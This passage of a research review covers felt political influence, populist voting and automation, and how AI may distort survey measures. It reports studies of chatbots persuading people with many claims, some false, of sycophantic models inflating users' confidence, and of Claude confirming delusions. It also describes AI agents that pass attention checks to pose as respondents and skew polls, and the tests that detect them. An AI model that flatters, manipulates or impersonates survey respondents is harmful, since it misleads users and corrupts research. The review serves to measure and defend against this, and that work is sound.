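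Dutch data show that distrust can lead people to vote for anti-establishment parties or to abstain. *Stable or variable distrust?* (van Alebeek, van der Meer and Hakhverdian, 2026) followed 6,455 people in a probability-based panel between 2008 and 2023. The researchers averaged each person's trust in the government, parliament, parties and politicians. After adjusting for education, income, ideology and other traits, they found that distrustful people had a 56 percent probability of planning to vote for an anti-establishment party, compared with 15 percent for trusting people. The probability of planning to abstain was 13 percent for distrustful people and 3 percent for trusting people.

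Van Alebeek and colleagues expected people whose distrust never changes to give up on elections, and people whose distrust comes and goes to vote for anti-establishment parties. They found no substantial difference of this kind. Their model doesn't include efficacy, so it doesn't test Gamson's explanation of who votes and who withdraws. The panel also measured voting intentions, and too few people admitted they would abstain.

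### The statement about having no say and support for Trump

RAND (2016) surveyed 3,037 Americans between 13 December 2015 and 6 January 2016, before anyone had voted for Donald Trump. Among likely Republican primary voters, those who agreed with the old American survey statement that people like them have no say had 86.5 percent higher odds of preferring Trump to all other Republican candidates. This estimate accounts for gender, age, race, employment, education, income, and attitudes towards Muslims, Hispanics and illegal immigrants.

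A percentage increase in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage increase in probability. Trump was the favourite of 38 percent of these voters. If half of them agreed with the statement, an odds ratio of 1.865 would mean that he was the favourite of about 45 percent of those who agreed and 31 percent of those who didn't. This rough conversion ignores the control variables, but a gap of about 14 points is substantial for a single survey question.

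Agreement with the statement did not significantly predict support for Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio, Hillary Clinton or Bernie Sanders, even though Sanders also campaigned against the establishment. Many Democrats may not have known him well enough. When RAND asked whether he "cares about people like you", 29 percent of Democrats didn't know, compared with 11 percent for Clinton. Feelings of powerlessness may therefore help only candidates whom people already see as a remedy.

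The result applies only to people who expected to vote. If Gamson was right, the Americans who felt most powerless planned not to vote, so a comparison among likely voters leaves them out.

### Powerless in what sense

In Europe, the link between external efficacy and populist voting varies greatly between parties. In *Becoming part of the gang?*, Krause and Wagner (2019) studied 36 populist parties in 23 EU countries, using interviews with about 1,100 people per country after the 2014 European elections. They measured external efficacy by asking whether parliament takes citizens' concerns seriously. They also accounted for internal efficacy, views on the economy and the EU, unemployment, and policy preferences such as opposition to immigration.

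People who felt ignored were significantly more likely to support eight of the parties and significantly less likely to support nine. Feeling ignored had no clear link to support for the other 19. Rooduijn similarly found in *What unites the voter bases of populist parties* that the voters of 15 western European populist parties did not have low political trust in common.

Researchers have also studied feelings that relate only indirectly to political influence. Using surveys from 20 rich democracies, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) found that people who placed themselves lower on a ladder from the bottom to the top of society were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. But the ladder measures perceived status rather than control, and a retired factory worker may feel that society no longer respects him and still run his own life as he likes.

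In *Who supports populism and what attracts them to it* (2016), Spruyt, Keppens and Van Droogenbroeck surveyed 1,577 people in Flanders and found that support for populism was strongest among stigmatised groups, whose members struggle to find a positive social identity. In *Populism, Persistent Republicanism and Declinism*, Elchardus and Spruyt used a separate Flemish survey of 2,330 people and found that populist views did not depend directly on a weak economic position or dissatisfaction with one's own life. These views were mainly associated with a belief that society is in decline. Both surveys measured agreement with populist ideas rather than votes.

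The distinction matters for choosing survey questions, since a steady mastery score would be no reason to expect populist parties to do badly.

### Whether populist attitudes are just low efficacy

If researchers count people as populist because they say that politicians ignore ordinary citizens, the link with low external efficacy is partly true by definition. Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues (2020), in *Populist Attitudes, Political Trust, and External Political Efficacy*, tested for this overlap with a factor analysis of Dutch data from 2018 and found that populist attitudes, trust and external efficacy were three different attitudes. Spruyt and his colleagues had also separated populism from low external efficacy.

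Low political efficacy and populism are distinct attitudes. Both include the belief that politicians don't listen, but populists also think that the people have a common will that politicians ought to follow. A voter who feels ignored but believes that the people disagree about nearly everything would score low on efficacy without being a populist.

Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues (2019), in *Is populism about more than discontent?*, analysed 1,351 people from the same Dutch data, controlling for education, sex, age and attitudes towards the economy, culture and the EU. People with stronger populist attitudes were more likely to vote for populist parties but no more likely to abstain. People with lower trust were more likely to abstain.

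However, a model that includes all these attitudes at once may understate the effect of powerlessness. If the welder feels ignored, then blames the elite and then votes for a populist party, the feeling affects his vote through blame. Comparing him only with people who blame the elite just as much removes that effect. A weak result for external efficacy in such a model wouldn't prove that feeling ignored was unimportant.

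Votes and voting intentions avoid the problem of definition, since surveys measure a preference for Trump separately from beliefs about whether officials listen. RAND's result is therefore more useful here than a correlation between two sets of attitudes.

### Parties that make their voters angrier

Supporting a populist party may also lead voters to believe that nobody listens to them. They might first choose the party for its position on immigration, then hear its leader say every week that the elite has betrayed them, and come to agree.

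Rooduijn, van der Brug and de Lange, in *Expressing or fuelling discontent?* (2016), used six waves of a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2013 and found that discontent leads people to support populist parties and that supporting these parties makes people more discontented. In *It's not just Trump* (2016), the same researchers report this pattern among supporters of both the right-wing Party for Freedom (PVV) and the left-wing Socialist Party. They think supporters probably become more discontented because they are exposed to the parties' messages, and warn of a spiral in which the parties create their own support.

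Belgian evidence supports the same conclusion. Hooghe and Dassonneville's *A Spiral of Distrust* used a five-year panel to examine whether protest parties keep democracy stable by letting people express their discontent. Van der Brug and colleagues report that people who voted for the Flemish nationalist parties N-VA and Vlaams Belang in 2009 became more distrustful than those who voted for the Christian Democrats. If voting for a protest party released anger, its voters should have become less distrustful.

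Studies that interview people only once exaggerate how much discontent drives populist voting. Suppose populist voters score 2 points higher than others on a scale of discontent, but scored only 1.2 points higher before they started supporting the party. The other 0.8 points appeared afterward, so they can't explain why these voters chose the party. RAND's survey has this weakness because Trump had already been campaigning for six months when it began.

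Discontent still seems to have some effect of its own. In the longer Dutch panel, people were more likely to favour an anti-establishment party in years when their trust was lower than usual for them. Fixed traits can't explain this. But the party's message may have caused the fall in trust, and van Alebeek and colleagues had no data on which messages people heard.

This feedback makes it harder to track lost influence with surveys. If a populist party grows, its supporters may come to feel less influential even though the government responds to them as much as before.

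### Attitudes towards minorities

Cultural attitudes may explain the vote better than powerlessness does. Tesler (2016), in *A newly released poll shows the populist power of Donald Trump*, used the same RAND survey to study resentment of African Americans, resentment of immigrants, and preference for white Americans over minority groups. Republican primary voters in the top quarter on all three measures were 44 points more likely to support Trump than those in the bottom quarter on all three.

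That is about three times the gap of roughly 14 points for having no say, but the comparison isn't fair because Tesler compared the extremes on three detailed measures, while the 14-point gap divides everyone by their response to a single statement. RAND also found that the statement predicted support for Trump among people with similar attitudes towards Muslims, Hispanics and illegal immigrants. RAND's published list of controls doesn't include resentment of African Americans, which could account for some of the remaining link between the statement and support for Trump.

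Diana Mutz followed the same Americans from October 2012 to October 2016 for *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*. Growing anxiety among traditionally high-status groups, such as white people, Christians and men, fitted her results better than the idea that people turned to Trump because of their own finances, which the results did not support. Trump also benefited because his positions on trade and China were closer to many voters' own than Mitt Romney's had been in 2012.

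Fear of losing status is hard to separate from the feeling of having no say. A man who thinks the government now listens to other groups instead of his own might agree with a survey statement that people like him have no say. His group may have lost some influence because others gained a fairer share. If so, his populist vote would be a reaction to a real loss, but not to the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

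### From robots to the ballot box

Automation is the cause most relevant to the effects of AI. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied industrial robots and voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used traits such as age, sex and education to estimate which occupations each person would probably have had before the robots arrived, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now drove a taxi would seem unaffected if judged by his current job. They then combined the risk of automation in those occupations with the pace of robot adoption in the country to measure each person's exposure.

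If a man with a given background had a 60 percent chance of doing factory work with an automation risk of 0.8, and a 40 percent chance of doing office work with a risk of 0.5, his expected risk would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. He counts as more exposed if his country is installing robots quickly. To reduce the influence of domestic politics and business conditions, the researchers also predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries.

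People who were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. An earlier version of the research, *We Were the Robots* (2019), also found that exposure lowered their satisfaction with government and their sense of political self-efficacy, which is close to felt influence. But these findings don't establish that the change in efficacy caused the change in votes. Exposed workers may have voted for the radical right because they were poorer, and feeling less influential may have been a separate result.

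The table shows which steps of the explanation the main studies measured.

| Study | Loss or threat | Feeling of powerlessness | Blame on elites | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Only as controls (income, employment) | Statement about having no say | Not in the published analysis | Preferred candidate |
| Krause and Wagner | Only as controls (unemployment, view of the economy) | Whether parliament takes concerns seriously | No | Likelihood of voting for each party |
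| Geurkink and colleagues | No | External efficacy | Populist attitudes | Party preference |
| Anelli and colleagues | Exposure to robots | Self-efficacy, in the earlier version | Only satisfaction with government, in the earlier version | Party choice |

Automation could add little to populist support by making workers feel powerless, even if every step in that process is real. Suppose automation makes an extra 5 in 100 exposed workers feel that they have no say, and that this feeling raises the chance of a populist vote by 14 percentage points, as in the rough conversion of RAND's result. Populist support among exposed workers would then rise by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 percentage points. If automation's total effect were much larger, most of it would have to come from other causes, such as lower wages or the decline of the workers' towns.

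Researchers do not yet know whether exposure to AI has similar effects. The robot data end seven years before the release of ChatGPT, and industrial robots mostly affected manual workers. Language models can do many of the tasks of translators, programmers and office staff, who tend to have more education and confidence in politics. On Gamson's account, such people might be more likely to mobilise than to withdraw. But they may not choose the radical right, and perhaps no party has taken up their complaint. To test each step from AI exposure to voting, researchers would need to interview workers before AI changes their jobs, then ask them regularly about their work, their say in politics, whom they blame and how they vote.

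### When the party wins

People who support populist parties because they feel ignored might feel less ignored once their party wins. The two parties whose supporters were most likely to feel heard in 2014 were Fidesz in Hungary and Smer in Slovakia, both of which were governing alone. More generally, Krause and Wagner found that feeling ignored added less to a party's support the more established the party was, based on its age, its size and whether it had been in government. The effect fell by 0.17 points for each unit on their index of establishment, or about 0.85 points over the index's whole range, from about −2 to almost 3. The pattern was weaker but remained when they left out four unusual parties, including Fidesz and Smer.

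The PVV and the Danish People's Party were exceptions. Both had supported minority governments but still did better among people who felt ignored. They may have looked like outsiders even while helping to keep a government in office.

These data come from one point in time, so they don't show whether anyone's feelings changed. If 70 of a party's 100 supporters feel ignored before it takes office and 30 do afterwards, 40 people may have started to feel heard, or 40 who felt ignored may have left and been replaced by 40 who feel heard.

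Atle Haugsgjerd (2019) found that supporters of Norway's right-wing Progress Party became more satisfied with democracy after it entered government in 2013. This finding concerns satisfaction, not felt powerlessness, and people whose party wins are usually more satisfied than people whose party loses.

The decline in external efficacy that Druckman and colleagues tracked in the United States continued after Trump's victory in 2016. In 2024, Republicans reported no more external efficacy than Democrats. ANES asks these questions after the election, so Republicans answered knowing that Trump had won again, but before he took office. The later jump in the share of Republicans who say their side is winning doesn't show whether they feel they have a say.

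Even when supporters report more efficacy after a victory, they may be expressing pleasure at winning rather than a gain in influence. Researchers could distinguish the two by surveying supporters before and after the government drops a policy that was the main reason most of them voted for it. If they report as much influence as before, their answers probably reflect pleasure at winning. Researchers could also survey supporters who disagree with the party's leader on some issue, since they can see whether he ever gives way.

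### What votes leave out

A high populist vote is evidence that many people want something different from what the established parties offer. It doesn't show whether they have lost influence, because people may vote populist for other reasons, such as opposition to immigration, anger about wages or a belief that the country is in decline. Populist voters also exercise influence by voting, especially if other parties change their policies to win them back.

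A low populist vote doesn't show that few people feel powerless. Swedes and Germans could feel ignored before 2006, when the Sweden Democrats had never won more than 3 percent in a national election and Germany's AfD didn't yet exist (it was founded in 2013). People who feel powerless may also respond by not voting. Researchers who use election results to measure powerlessness should therefore count abstention as well, and ask non-voters whether they are content or have given up.

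Even that would mostly detect losses that people have noticed and blame on politicians, not a government's gradually shrinking need for its citizens.

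## How AI could change people's reports of their own influence

Surveys could miss the same gradual loss that votes miss, because AI may change how people judge their influence as well as how much they have. This can happen even if every respondent is a real person who answers honestly. A simple model shows how:

report = standard + sensitivity × actual influence + error.

The standard is the number of points a person would report with no influence. It is higher for people who expect little, because a small amount of say seems like a lot to them. Sensitivity is how many points the report changes when actual influence changes by one point. The error covers chance, as in the earlier model for comparing countries. Unlike that model, this one links answers to actual influence rather than to what people believe about their influence, so mistaken beliefs also affect the standard or the sensitivity.

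| | Standard | Sensitivity | Actual influence | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Later, with the same expectations | 0 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Later, with lower expectations | 15 | 1 | 45 | 60 |

Someone who saw only the reports in the first and last rows would conclude that nothing had changed. If sensitivity is low, even a small shift in expectations can hide a large loss. At a sensitivity of 0.2, losing 15 points of influence lowers the report by only 3 points, so a 3-point rise in the standard cancels that drop. Felt and actual influence seem only weakly linked in national politics, so AI might not have to change expectations much to hide a loss of influence there.

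### Persuasion about who listens

AI could raise or lower people's reports of their own influence by persuading them that institutions do or don't respond to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by about 14 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by about 8, and randomly chosen online workers by about 5.

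The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People who read a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

These experiments measured opinions on policy, not how much influence people felt they had. But people can rarely check how responsive their government is, so a long list of examples might easily persuade them. A chatbot could list thirty occasions when ministers gave in to protests or thirty when they ignored them, and both lists could be accurate.

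AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. If a third of adults had one such conversation, and it changed their sense of their own influence by as much, the national average would move by only about 0.6 points after those months. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

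AI can also make an institution seem attentive without arguing for anything. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) found that AI edits to civil servants' replies made citizens feel more listened to and raised their trust in government. If a council politely refuses a citizen's request, she may then report more influence than before, even though her actual influence has not changed.

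Persuasion can also lower people's reports of their own influence. Wuttke and colleagues tested warnings about AI in government that had this effect, and a chatbot that repeatedly argues that protest is futile might similarly discourage people whose representatives do respond. An analyst could mistake the resulting drop for a real loss of influence.

Warning people about AI persuasion may offer some protection against it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed a general warning to randomly chosen participants before a language model tried to change their views.

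### Flattery and confidence

Language models tend to agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In a related experiment, it made no difference whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human.

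*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants rated their support for gun control, for example, and their certainty about it, before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also came to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, and they thought the chatbots were unbiased.

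A chatbot can raise confidence without praise or false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to work out a rule about numbers. Suppose the rule allows any increasing series, but a user suspects it allows only even numbers. A chatbot meant to be helpful may give her 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Both examples fit her guess, so she becomes surer of it and never sees the odd numbers that would prove her wrong. Among 105 people who used a default GPT chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations.

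None of these findings concern political efficacy. Still, if a chatbot regularly praises someone's analysis of the budget, she might agree more strongly that she is good at assessing political issues, even if she has learned nothing. Surveys commonly use that statement to measure internal efficacy. Her external efficacy might fall at the same time, because the surer she is that she is right about the budget, the more a government that rejects her view will seem not to listen.

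### Wanting less, or using a different yardstick

People may also adapt to having less influence by coming to want less of it. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People don't adapt deliberately, so asking them whether they have lowered their standards won't help. A better test is to offer them more influence and see whether they want it.

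In a related argument about poverty, Amartya Sen said that people in lasting hardship may learn to want little and be content with small improvements. One of his examples was a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were far less likely than widowers to report poor health, though Sen didn't think the widows were healthier.

People can feel more influential because they want less. Suppose a resident wants ten things from her council and gets four. If she stops wanting the other six, she has everything she wants, and she may conclude that the council listens to her. One way to test this would be to offer people a real choice, such as whether software reads their scans, and see whether those who said they didn't want a say choose anyway.

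Response shift can change a person's answers even if she wants the same things as before. Health researchers noticed that seriously ill patients sometimes rate their quality of life as highly as they did before they fell ill. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three ways this can happen, and each could affect reports of influence. In recalibration, a person's standard for each answer changes, so someone who used to expect a meeting with a ministry might now count an automatic reply as "some say". In reprioritisation, she gives more weight to areas where she still has control, such as her own schedule. In reconceptualisation, the words change meaning for her, and "having a say" might come to mean that a chatbot answers her questions about a policy.

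The evidence for these processes comes mostly from research on illness and poverty. Whether AI triggers them is still speculation, though they seem more likely if people lose influence slowly, because they then have time to get used to the loss.

### Views that a machine supplied

People can also adopt an opinion from a machine and regard it as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant based on GPT-3 and set up to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without an assistant. The assistants shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Only about a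 third of the people who shared their assistant's opinion, and about a fifth of those who didn't, thought it had affected their argument.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that openly argues with them than an AI that completes their sentences.

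*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people don't feel influenced. The writers made their own choices and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they chose from.

Biased AI writing assistants could make people feel more influential by shifting their views toward what the government already plans to do. Suppose 40 out of 100 citizens support a plan that the government will carry out anyway, and the assistants persuade another 10. When the plan goes ahead, 50 people see the government do what they want, and some of them will take this as a sign that it listens. None of the citizens has gained any influence, but the company that controls the assistants may have.

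### What happens in real conversations

Researchers designed the tasks in all these experiments. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

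Their example is a person who has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. In the last case, she might feel she had taken part in politics, although the authorities never received her actual view.

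A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. The severe rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary, and the last column is converted from the study's percentages.

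| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

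Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development. Users usually invited it by asking what to do or whether they were right. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies or criminal networks were persecuting them, which would probably lower how much influence they felt they had.

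The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't determine which of these explanations was correct.

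Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential above average, but ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. This result is more worrying for surveys of felt influence, because people who don't notice that they have been misled have no reason to report it.

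#### How far to trust a machine's ratings

The researchers checked the software against human raters, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Software that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

Rare events are also hard to count. The rate of conversations rated severe for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. If the software wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors. Other errors lower the count. The first filter missed slightly more than 10 percent of the relevant cases, and a user who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise estimates.

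The study covers only one company's consumer product, and that company's models did the rating. It also doesn't measure influence over society. Under its definition, a well-informed person who acts on her own values is fully empowered even if no official ever listens to her.

### How researchers could detect the change

No published study appears to have shown that AI has changed the results of a repeated national survey of political efficacy. In the OECD's surveys, the share of people who feel they have a say barely changed between 2021 and 2025, while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. Either people's sense of having a say changed little, or changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

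*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) addresses the question more directly than the persuasion experiments. It asked 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle about their political efficacy before and after they used a generative AI tool about local public comments. But they used the tool for only about seven minutes. And because all 72 used it, any change could have come from thinking about local politics rather than from the tool.

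Response-shift researchers use the "then-test" to detect changes in the standards people apply when they rate themselves. Suppose a woman rates her influence at 60 in 2026 and again at 60 in 2029. In 2029 the interviewer also asks her to re-rate her 2026 influence by the standards she uses now. If she answers 75, her standard has become more lenient by 15 points, and her influence has fallen by 15 points on a constant standard. However, the test relies on memory, and someone who thinks everything used to be better would give the same answer.

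Anchoring vignettes don't depend on memory. If a survey describes the same invented people every few years, a change in how respondents rate them must come from the respondents. For example, if the average rating of a woman who collects signatures rises from 30 to 45 while self-ratings stay at 60, the corrected self-rating has fallen by 15 points. This correction fails if AI changes what the story means. Once software writes most petitions, people may think signatures achieve less than they used to.

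Researchers could also follow AI users and non-users over time. Suppose both groups start out rating their influence at 50 on average, and users fall to 48 while non-users fall to 44. Both groups live under the same government, so a general loss of influence should affect both, and the 4-point difference may be due to AI. But users may also have gained real influence, if AI helps them write successful appeals, or the groups may differ in other ways, such as income.

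An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give members of a large panel an AI assistant, randomly assigning each person a sycophantic or a more critical version. If both versions are equally useful, a difference in felt influence after a year would probably come from the flattery. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, could be a model because it measured political efficacy midway and at the end.

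The experiment would need about 3,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference on a 100-point scale, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 30. A 2-point difference is roughly what remained of AI's persuasive effect after several months. Comparisons with non-users should start soon, because as fewer people avoid chatbots, those who still do will probably become less like everyone else.

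## Bots and language-model answers in survey panels

People whose views AI has shaped still give their own answers in a survey, but a language model can also supply the answers itself, and an online questionnaire stores both the same way. Suppose a company pays panel members a dollar to complete a survey about whether the government listens to them. One member pastes the open-ended question into a chatbot and submits its reply, but answers the multiple-choice questions herself. Another tells an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, to fill in the whole survey. A third has opened 200 accounts under false names and runs an agent in each.

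Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that researchers often confuse these three cases, although each needs different evidence. Catching people who paste in text shows that the first happens. One agent completing one survey shows that the second is possible. The third is much harder to carry out, because the accounts also have to pass the panel's entry checks, build up a believable history and avoid behaving alike over many surveys. Researchers have plenty of evidence on the first case and a growing amount on the second, but hardly any that the third occurs.

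### People who ask a chatbot

In research that Zulkey (2024) describes, a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. Someone who did so once counts the same as someone who always does, so the share of AI answers in any one survey may not be a third.

Researchers can also record what participants do on the page. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla, Werner and colleagues found that 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Their first account, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), described up to 45 percent of answers as evidently produced with AI. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), says only that the copying and pasting suggests this. The second wording is better, because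 people also copy text to look up a word. In the main study, which had several protections, 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste.

Xu and Malkin (2026) compared survey platforms in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In summer 2025 they surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and flagged people who admitted using AI or who pasted text in a suspicious pattern. They flagged 8 percent on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Each platform's group had only about 50 people, so the 8 percent were four people, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

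They also tried to reduce the use of AI. They asked a further 50 people on Prolific to answer without it and flagged none of them, though the drop from four people to none could be chance. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5 percent of participants there may still have used AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

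For measures of felt influence, flagged people's answers to tick-box questions matter most. In Xu and Malkin's survey, their answers differed from everyone else's on six of nine such questions. But they also did worse on a reading question that chatbots answer easily (67 percent correct, against 91 percent), so many were probably ticking the boxes themselves without reading. The comparison is also largely between platforms, since 41 of the 46 flagged people came from MTurk, compared with 8 of the other 153.

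### An agent that passes the usual checks

Concern about the second case grew after November 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. He had built an agent that played an invented person, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing style to the person's education. According to the abstract, reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks catch careless respondents, for instance by telling them which answer to choose. Software that follows instructions well should pass them, so the result matters mainly to researchers who had relied on such checks to prove that a respondent was human.

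Westwood also showed that the agent could follow instructions to shift the result of a poll. This wouldn't take many fake respondents. If 31 percent of real respondents report having a say in government, 72 fake ones who all answer yes in a sample of 1,000 would raise the figure to 36 percent. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a real survey of felt influence.

Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood's agent took a survey but never had to join a panel and stay on it. They add that nobody can check his results, because he has not released his code. This objection holds even though he has an obvious reason to withhold the code, since others could use it to cheat.

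#### A dispute over how common this is

Westwood and Samuel Frederick followed up with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting, and concluded that contamination was "real and substantial". Pasting is mostly a sign of people copying in AI answers, so the audit is weaker evidence about agents than its conclusion suggests. Rothschild and colleagues complain that the audit was released without the questionnaire, the sampling plan or the analysis. They also think its rate is too high, because Westwood and Frederick apparently hadn't first used the known methods for discouraging and filtering out AI answers. The complaint about disclosure is hard to answer. The complaint about the rate is weaker, because many researchers don't use those methods either.

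PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's work, rejected this criticism in May 2026, and the five critics then posted it online. One of them works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in people trusting online panels, and another used to advise it. Four of the five also helped write *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, so they can't be dismissed as spokesmen for Prolific.

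Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee among them, also led a Prolific-funded study that appeared in April 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's software flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier trial, the software flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

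The software raised no false alarms among 124 people, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent, so the few responses flagged outside MTurk may all have come from humans. Gordon thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. But an agent that the software missed would look like an excellent respondent, so good data quality can't rule agents out. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, points out that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't test its software.

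### Twelve tests and a human baseline

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for detecting AI into one survey. They had 211 people complete it in person while research assistants watched. They also gave it to three commercial agents and to agents that outside experts had designed to avoid detection.

The people tested in person were an essential comparison, because more than 16 percent of them failed some of the tests. A researcher who used one of those tests online would have reported many bots even if every participant were human. Other tests caught very few people or bots. Five tests worked, meaning that fewer than 2 percent of people failed them and more than 40 percent of the commercial agents did. These tests checked for unnatural typing, answers that only software would know, responses to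 instructions that humans couldn't see, and automated use of the browser.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests. The table's last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from each sample's size.

| Source of respondents | People | Failed at least one test | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|
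| In person | 211 | 2.4% | 1–5% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 4–10% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 5–16% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 7–16% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 6–21% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 9–22% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 13–28% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% | 32–51% |

The small samples make the middle of this ranking unreliable, and Verasight and Clickworker could easily change places in another sample. MTurk is clearly the worst, while Prolific respondents did not differ significantly from the people tested in person. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figure matters mostly for judging older studies.

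A failed test doesn't prove that a bot gave the answers. People at home can look things up or paste in text, which the people in the room could hardly do under supervision. If the tests caught every agent and people at home failed them as rarely as people in the room, the share of agents on Prolific would be

(6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 3.7 percent.

If people at home fail the tests a little more often, the share could be zero. It could also be higher, because the tests caught one of the commercial agents only two thirds of the time when a human helped it. At that detection rate, the estimate for Prolific rises to 5.6 percent.

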